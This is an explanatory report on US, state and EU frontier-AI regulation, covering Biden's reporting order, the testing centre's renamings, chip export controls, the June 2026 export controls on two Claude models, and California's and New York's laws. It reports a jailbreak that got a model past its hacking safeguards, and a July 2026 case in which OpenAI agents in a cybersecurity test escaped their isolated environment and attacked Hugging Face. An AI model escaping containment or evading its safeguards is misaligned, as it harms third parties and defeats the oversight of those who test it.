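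The legal argument for the reports was plausible but untested. In proposing to make them permanent, Commerce argued in the Federal Register (2024) that weapons makers already use AI, so officials need to know which companies can build the best models and whether those models are reliable enough for military use. Officials also need to know whether an enemy could sabotage the models and what it could do with similar ones. Critics replied that Congress wrote the act to keep factories supplying the armed forces, not to support a general safety regime for software. Commerce's argument is strongest for questions about capacity and security, and weaker for a company's tests of whether its chatbot would help a terrorist. Judges might well have been sceptical after *West Virginia v. EPA*, but no company sued. Answering a confidential survey was a small burden, and the leading developers had already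 promised the White House in 2023 that they would test their models and share information about risks.

The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models on the companies' computers. Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for these rules. Commerce proposed them in January 2024 but did not finalize them before he left office.

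### The unfinished rule

The survey was a single request, but the order called for information "on an ongoing basis". Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, the successor to the export bureau that ran the encryption controls, therefore proposed a standing rule on 9 September 2024 (Mayer Brown, *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*, 2024). Companies would have reported every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. A company that fell below the thresholds would have had to file seven more quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed.

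The bureau took comments until 11 October. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, criticised the computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Regulators like to use computing power because it is easy to measure before a model exists. But it is an imperfect guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute. The proposal partly addressed this by letting Commerce update the technical conditions.

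AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, still listed the rule as unfinished in mid-November. By then Trump had won the election on a platform that promised to repeal the order. The bureau had only 101 days between the end of the comment period and his inauguration to read the comments, answer them and get the final text through White House review. Lack of time seems a better explanation for the unfinished rule than any worry officials may have had that the new Congress would cancel a late rule under the Congressional Review Act, since that risk did not stop the same bureau from issuing the Diffusion Rule in January. Congress had exempted export rules from prior public comment, so the bureau had no comments to answer before publishing that one.

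A final rule would have survived the revocation, but the new administration could probably have repealed it without much difficulty, because Commerce had described the rule as a way of carrying out Biden's order.

### After the revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, where it was the 59th item on a list of Biden's orders (section 2(ggg), according to the legal database CounselStack). Three days later he signed another order (Federal Register, 2025) telling officials to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110 and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy of promoting American AI.

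Unlike the DNA-screening requirement, which was in grant terms, the reporting duty ended at once because the only instruction to collect the information was in Biden's order. Commerce could still send another survey under the Defense Production Act if a president or secretary wanted one. The companies' answers remain confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether the government learned anything useful from the survey.

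The Trump administration replaced the guidance on how federal agencies use AI but kept parts of it. In March 2024 the White House budget office had told agencies to appoint chief AI officers, publish inventories of their AI systems and apply minimum safeguards to any system that could affect people's rights or safety. Trump gave the office 60 days to revise these instructions, and it issued a new memorandum on 3 April 2025, ten days late. The memorandum kept the chief AI officers and the inventories. It merged the rights and safety categories into one, called "high-impact" AI, and gave agencies another year to put safeguards in place, including testing before use and human oversight. It also put much more emphasis on adopting AI quickly.

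The budget office could not cancel the guidance without replacing it. The AI in Government Act of 2020, which Trump signed in his first term, requires the office to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI and update it every two years. A 2022 law separately requires the inventories.

### The testing centre and its three names

The Biden administration announced the U.S. AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after the order. The order directed NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, to write safety guidelines and find ways to test models, but it did not mention an institute. Commerce set one up inside NIST to do the work, so it did not disappear when Trump revoked the order, but no statute protected it.

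The U.S. AI Safety Institute was meant to develop the science of AI safety. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their new models before and after release. That autumn it tested models from both companies jointly with its British counterpart. It also set up a task force on national security risks with the Defense Department, the NSA and other agencies.

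The institute's future looked doubtful in early 2025, when the administration left it out of an AI summit in Paris. Yet Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the announcement renaming it gave it largely the same responsibilities. On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported that Lutnick pledged that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" but said the centre would keep commercial AI secure. In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) found his wording somewhat contradictory and thought the emphasis had shifted from safety to secure innovation.

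The second renaming followed an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. NIST was using the new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), by the next day, when it last updated *Careers at CAISSI*. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, notes that the order defines the new term using the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence and does not change statutory documents. The new wording therefore does not change what any law covers.

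The centre's tasks changed much more at the first renaming than at the second. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a centre that makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models for hidden backdoors and resists "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. The Safety Institute had no comparable duty to oppose foreign regulation. National security testing continued throughout. The task force has grown to more than ten agencies, according to NIST, and developers still volunteer their most capable models for testing before release.

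Officials also found new uses for the centre. It has evaluated several models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. In 2026 it agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. GSA expects the work to help agencies adopt AI faster. The consortium of outside organisations that had advised the Safety Institute also continued. But ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reports that in May 2026 NIST removed "safety" from the consortium's name and added promoting American AI to its work.

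The centre is weaker than this activity suggests. Congress gave the Safety Institute $10 million for 2024, and the centre still receives the same amount each year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). In April 2026 officials hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and NIST's director has filled in since. None of the centre's six teams was hiring at the end of September.

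By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. NIST still lists recent guidance under the CAISSI name, including a draft on measuring how much AI helps people perform tasks, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a new test of chemistry risks. But guidance on how to test a model does not replace published test results. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that this will let politics influence the findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

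### The AI Diffusion Rule

Commerce announced its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. It was an interim final rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It took effect immediately, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, and Commerce took comments in the meantime.

The AI Diffusion Rule divided countries into three groups. Companies could ship advanced AI chips freely to 18 close allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Countries already under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, remained almost entirely cut off. Each of the remaining countries, well over a hundred, faced a cap equivalent to about 50,000 leading chips through 2027. Small orders did not count towards the cap, and a government could double it by signing an agreement with the United States. Large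 cloud companies could apply for authorisations to build data centres in capped countries if they met security requirements.

The Diffusion Rule also created the first export classification for AI model weights. A company would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in Biden's order, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and the 18 favoured countries. Models with public weights were exempt, as were closed models less capable than the best public ones. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved, without an amendment to the rule. Commerce had taken years to make a comparable allowance for published encryption code.

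Supporters said capping chip exports would keep the most powerful computing in friendly countries and make it harder for China to obtain chips through intermediaries. Nvidia, the main supplier, and Oracle opposed the rule. Governments in the middle group, including Poland and Switzerland, resented their position, and the European Commission objected that the rule split EU members between groups. Some critics predicted that capped countries would turn to Chinese chips instead.

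On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the bureau announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. In its press release, the bureau argued that the rule "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Accounts that date the rescission to January 2025 confuse the rule with Executive Order 14110, whose revocation could not have ended the rule because the rule rested on the export statute.

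A press release cannot repeal a regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it would publish a notice in the Federal Register to formalise the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule, and later issue a replacement. Months afterwards the notice had not appeared, and the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, unenforced. The promise not to enforce it was enough for chip companies, because only the government can bring a case under the export rules. Congress could have cancelled the rule more cleanly under the Congressional Review Act, but that would have barred the Commerce Department from issuing anything similar.

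The administration negotiated with individual countries instead of imposing caps. The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page lists approvals for G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia chips. Both countries would have been in the capped group. Commerce did not replace the control on model weights at the time, so it had no existing classification to use when it decided to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

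### The October 2022 chip controls

The Biden administration's earlier limits on chip exports to China came from the same bureau under the same statute, also without prior public comment, but they had a very different history. Commerce began in August 2022 by sending is-informed letters to Nvidia and AMD. It uses these letters to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. On 7 October the bureau issued a general rule covering advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and most of it took effect within two weeks.

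Nvidia soon designed versions of its chips that communicated just slowly enough to fall below the limits. Commerce tightened the rule in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another compliant chip, the H20. This supports the case for rules that can be changed quickly, since Congress could hardly have amended a statute each time a company designed a chip to avoid it.

Trump kept the controls but used them more erratically. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales of the H20 to China, again by letter. It reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. Critics said this looked like a tax on exports, which the Constitution forbids. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a much stronger chip, the H200, if the government received 25 percent, and in January 2026 the bureau changed its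 rules to consider such sales case by case. The government has also moved to tighten enforcement. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, reported a new interim final rule in November.

### Why some policies lasted

| Policy | Legal basis | After January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs | Executive order using the Defense Production Act | Ended with the order |
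| Guidance on agencies' use of AI | Memoranda that a 2020 statute requires | Replaced in April 2025, with its main structure intact |
| Testing centre | Commerce secretary's decision | Renamed twice, still testing models |
| Diffusion Rule | Agency rule under the 2018 export statute | Withdrawn before compliance was due |
| Limits on chips for China | Agency rules under the 2018 export statute | Still in force, with looser limits on some chips |

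Legal form does not explain most of this pattern. The Diffusion Rule and the China controls had the same legal form, but only the China controls survived. The testing centre had the weakest legal basis of the five, since Lutnick could have closed it with a memorandum, yet it outlasted a published rule.

Support from outside the administration does more to explain why the centre survived. When Lutnick kept its main functions, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, credited lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson's group had campaigned for the centre, so he had reason to stress its popularity, but later statements support his account. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the White House science director told Congress in January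 2026 that the centre would benefit from more resources, and that the sponsor of a bill to write it into law suggested close to $100 million a year. OpenAI has also asked for more support for it. Developers gain a single government contact with access to classified expertise, and they can decline to take part. They had no similar reason to defend the compulsory reports, and the public never saw their contents.

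The administration also kept the measures it could use. The centre's evaluations of Chinese models served Trump's aim of competing with China, and the chip controls gave him something to trade in negotiations with Beijing. Members of both parties in Congress complained when he loosened them. The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, had powerful opponents and got in the way of chip deals that Trump wanted to make in the Gulf. It was only a week old when he took office, so no company had yet reorganised its business around it, whereas the China controls had been in force for more than two years.

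These explanations are hard to separate with only five policies, because useful policies tend to attract supporters. Legal form most clearly affected what a hostile or indifferent administration could do to a policy without formally ending it. Officials could leave the testing centre without a permanent director and stop publishing its findings, because no statute prevented them. The budget office could rewrite its guidance, but the 2020 act still required it to issue some.

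## The June 2026 order on frontier AI and the export controls on two Claude models

After President Trump revoked Biden's reporting order, no federal rule required a developer to show officials a frontier model before releasing it. The administration began to reconsider in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). In June Trump signed an order inviting developers to show the government their best models. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to switch off two models worldwide.

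### Executive Order 14409

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May, with technology executives watching in the Oval Office. He cancelled because he disliked the text and did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that the earlier plan gave the government 90 days to review a model, and that industry leaders argued this would slow them down. On 2 June, Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit, without a ceremony.

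Most of the order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the defence of government computers and critical infrastructure. Section 3 covers frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up two things:

1. A classified benchmark of AI models' ability to carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the NSA uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
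2. A voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model it is developing is covered, give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early.

Under the order, the 30 days run up to the day the developer plans to give the model to its other trusted partners. That may be much earlier than the model's public release, which news reports described as the end of the period.

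Section 3(c) bars officials from reading section 3 as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Trump cited no particular statute, so the order could not have imposed such a requirement on private companies anyway. But section 3(c) applies only to section 3, and another provision preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including Commerce's power over exports.

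The White House said it was not overseeing all new models, because doing so would chill free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but told O'Brien that it gave the NSA director too much discretion. He feared the government could "weaponize" the process against companies it was fighting, and named Anthropic as an example. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, supported the order but complained that the administration was rebuilding something it had hastily dismantled the year before.

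### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards that blocked requests resembling hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending software.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic needed a licence to send either model out of the United States, to transfer it between or within foreign countries, or to release it to a foreign person inside the United States. The requirement would last until Commerce revised or withdrew it. According to Gizmodo, Lutnick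 threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply, but did not mention cybersecurity.

The letter covered anyone who was not an American citizen or lawful permanent resident, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by midnight it had disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The company could apply for licences, but officials review applications with a presumption of denial under the regulation Lutnick cited.

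On 14 June cybersecurity experts published an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls, and more than 80 eventually signed it. On 16 June Bloomberg published Lutnick's own letter, making the legal basis for the controls public.

Commerce eased the controls on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained restricted. On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The controls had taken effect three days after the models came out and lasted 18 days.

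### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak" for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model to get past its safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagree about how dangerous it was and how the company responded.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Anthropic's account and the administration's, which came from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic demonstrated the jailbreak, and officials asked the company to fix it or withdraw the model. He said that Anthropic refused, so the government reluctantly used export controls. He also claimed that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product before safety.

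Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. When a member asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the problem with the White House, he would not confirm it. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He said such assessments were the job of Commerce's AI testing centre, not his bureau.

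Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the letter, said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and it had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find. Anthropic said that thousands of hours of testing before the launch, some of it by the American and British governments, had produced no "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no frontier developer could release anything.

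By 30 June Anthropic had studied the Amazon report and acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It said that every model it tested could do the same, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic said that researchers at the government's testing centre had examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

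Anthropic has the better evidence on how unusual the jailbreak's results were, because it named other models that produced the same results, while Lutnick's letter contained no technical findings. The public has little evidence beyond the administration's word that Anthropic refused to act, but the company did not answer that charge in either of its statements.

The government's best argument is that officials could reasonably have treated a narrow jailbreak, found within days, as a warning of a broader one. Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5 with safeguards added, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model. A broader jailbreak would therefore have given the public abilities that no rival model offered. Anthropic itself had predicted that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Officials did not make this argument in the letter.

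Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests the government might apply. Under an incremental-risk test, it restricts a model only if the model lets an adversary do something that other available tools do not. Under a capability test, it can restrict a model for having any sensitive ability. Hoefer thinks the capability test has a serious rationale, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and waiting for proof may mean acting too late. The test is also easier to administer, since officials don't have to track what every other model can do. But nearly every frontier model has some sensitive ability, so Commerce could restrict almost any of them.

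### Two provisions that fit badly

Lutnick relied on a regulation about foreign military intelligence and on 50 U.S.C. 4817, a section of the 2018 export statute that covers emerging and foundational technologies. According to its text on FindLaw, several departments must first identify technologies essential to national security through a process that includes notice and comment. The commerce secretary then controls those technologies, either by publishing regulations or, in the interim, by telling a company that it needs a licence. Such a notice, called an is-informed letter, can take effect at once, but this section seems to allow one only for a technology that has been identified.

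The identification process also resembles the incremental-risk test. Officials must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, whether controls would hurt American development, and whether controls would slow its spread. President Clinton avoided similar questions about encryption in 1996 by declaring the relevant provisions inapplicable.

Kessler told the House that this letter had not gone through interagency review, and that is-informed letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. His answer is consistent with 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which does not require interagency review, but it is much weaker under section 4817, whose interim controls apply to technologies identified by an interagency process.

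The regulation has a different problem, which is that it concerns the military intelligence services of certain countries, while Lutnick's letter restricted Canadians, Britons and engineers in San Francisco. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* allows Commerce to require a licence for specific exports that pose an "unacceptable risk" of reaching those services or serving their purposes. The countries include China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela, along with embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea.

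Commerce's best defence is that the regulation also covers the risk of "diversion". A Russian intelligence officer could open an account in another country, or get someone else to do it, so a ban on Russian users would be easy to evade. But he could also use an American's account, and the letter still allowed Americans to have accounts. The same reasoning would justify a worldwide ban on almost any online product useful to spies. Is-informed letters are normally much narrower. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce regularly uses them to stop a company from selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

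Such arguments are hard to take to court because the 2018 statute exempts most of Commerce's export decisions from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, 2024). A company can't ask a judge to cancel a letter merely because officials gave poor reasons. If it argues that they exceeded the statute, government lawyers could respond that judges still owe Commerce some deference, because the Supreme Court based *Loper Bright* on the Administrative Procedure Act, from which the 2018 statute is exempt.

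### Whether a prompt is an export

Fable 5 runs on computers that Anthropic controls or rents. A user sends it a prompt over the internet and receives an answer, but not the model weights. Commerce can require a licence for that exchange only if it counts as an export.

How export controls apply to foreigners inside the United States depends on the deemed-export rule, which covers the "release" of controlled technology or source code. According to Harvard Law Review, Commerce said in 2016 that a theoretical chance of access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

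The essay predicts that Commerce will reply by pointing to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a huge number of another model's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models. On this argument, if users can copy a model by questioning it, answering their questions may amount to releasing it. The weakness of this argument is that Commerce has not treated the possibility of reconstructing source code as a release.

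Rozenshtein considers two other theories. A control on the model weights would be the easiest to defend, because the weights are plainly technology. But it would reach only people who can access the weights, such as foreign employees at Anthropic, and might exclude the researchers best able to repair the safeguards. Alternatively, Commerce could control particular answers from the models, because export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models and identified no such answers.

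In January, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. Its members evidently doubted that existing law went that far. The encryption cases of the 1990s do not settle whether it does, because Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish their code, while Anthropic kept Fable's private. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights stay in the United States and only access to their capabilities crosses the border.

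### The Legion suit and the House letter

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company asked the judge to vacate the directive and planned to seek an injunction.

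Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded both the 2018 statute and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and that no export classification covered access to a model in the cloud. It also invoked the exemption for informational materials that had protected TikTok in 2020. Section 4817 forbids the commerce secretary to use its controls on technology described in that exemption, although Harvard Law Review describes the exemption as limiting the emergency powers act but not export rules. By relying on section 4817, Lutnick may have strengthened Legion's argument, but a court would still have had to decide that a model or its answers were informational materials.

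The June controls ended before any court ruled on them. Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, reported in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. In the encryption litigation, the government had also replaced its rules twice before the courts finally settled whether the old ones were valid. A court is unlikely to review controls that last 18 days unless the affected company immediately seeks an emergency order, and Anthropic negotiated instead.

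Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also asked for an explanation. Their letter to Lutnick of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked 12 questions, including whether Commerce had followed the process in section 4817, what evidence linked the models to military intelligence, and whether the department had tested rival models against the same standard. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic the evidence and a chance to fix the problem before acting, and who would decide when the models could return. They requested answers by 26 June, the day Commerce first eased the controls.

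### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Some critics suspected that officials had singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) traces that dispute to contract terms forbidding the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses. It refused, and in March he designated Claude a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco held that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism of the Pentagon, and called it "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September the federal appeals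 court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which rested on a 2018 procurement security law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing authorised national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, and the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Neither case was about the export controls, but Lin's finding of retaliation makes the critics' suspicion more plausible.

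### The voluntary framework after June

To end the controls, Anthropic agreed to much of what the June order had only invited companies to do. It promised to let officials test models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before a broad release. It also promised staff and computing power for government testing, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. Some of these commitments extended work the company had been doing with the government for nearly two years. In the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks, according to DW.

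R Street argues that the 12 June letter was the mandatory preclearance that section 3(c) had disclaimed. The letter is legally compatible with that section because Lutnick used the export statute, not the order. R Street's argument is stronger on the practical effect. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. A developer can still decline to share a model under the order, but it must consider that Commerce might restrict the model within days of its release.

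OpenAI has faced similar pressure. Axios reported in June that the company had called the government's reviews of its model unsustainable, and the White House later told it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026).

The framework was due on 1 August. Two days later, SiliconANGLE reported that White House cybersecurity officials had finished an outline and would show a draft to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The White House had not published how companies would submit models, how officials would test them, or what would happen after a bad result. The benchmark is classified, so a developer may have to ask the government whether its model is covered.

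## State and European frontier AI laws, and the executive order against state laws

President Trump's June 2026 order left developers free to decline federal testing, so the standing legal duties on frontier developers come from statutes that California, New York and the European Union have passed for the largest AI developers. Trump set out to undo the state laws in December 2025, after the Senate had voted almost unanimously against blocking them.

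### California's SB 53

California's first attempt to regulate frontier AI was SB 1047, introduced in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to build in a way to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report stressed transparency. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, Senator Scott Wiener wrote the report's ideas into a pending bill, SB 53, within weeks of its final version. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, a year after Wiener introduced it and about six months after the main duties entered the text.

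The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure in Biden's order, and counts any later fine-tuning towards the total. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts some duties on every developer of such a model and more on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

- publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it;
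- publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and any outside testing;
- send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days and must not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

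Under SB 53, each company writes its own safety framework and the state can penalise it for breaking its commitments, but the law sets no safety standard. Vague commitments are therefore hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework, properly read, did not require them for that model. California has announced no penalty under the law. Incident reports are confidential, and the state's first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027.

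The reporting duty turned out to be narrow. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part in the attack. A state emergency official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

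The reason is how the law defines a critical incident. Three of the four kinds require death, bodily injury or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Someone could argue that the July attack qualified because OpenAI's agents escaped its controls, but an agent can escape controls without deceiving its developer. Legislators defined incidents narrowly to spare companies from reporting every malfunction. As a result, companies need not report near misses, the incidents that would give the state the most warning. The law requires California's technology department to recommend updates each year to the definitions of the companies and models it covers, but changing any definition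 takes another act of the legislature.

### New York rewrote its law before it took effect

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. In a memorandum quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the law's entire text with one largely copied from SB 53. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the changes.

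| Provision | As signed in December 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Independent audit | Every year | None |
| Large developer | Spent over $5 million on computing for one model and over $100 million in total | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
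| Protection for whistleblowers | Dedicated section | None |
| Regulator | Homeland security and emergency services division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

The RAISE Act thus lost its strongest provisions before it took effect. It kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, much shorter than California's, and gained some features that SB 53 lacks. Large developers must file a statement with the regulator, renew it at least every two years and pay towards the cost of oversight. The regulator may also write rules, including additional reporting requirements, without new legislation. New York could therefore respond much faster than California to a gap like the one the Hugging Face attack exposed, although a later governor's appointee could choose to do as little as possible. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 22 months after its introduction, so it has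 no enforcement record yet.

### The European Union's duties for general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 with no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during negotiations, mostly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

Every provider must keep technical documentation, give businesses that build on its model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", a threshold that covers more models than the American one, which is ten times higher. Providers of such models must also notify the Commission, test the models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious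 incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can change the threshold, subject to objection by the European Parliament or the member states' governments. DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the EU requires disclosure to regulators, whereas California requires publication.

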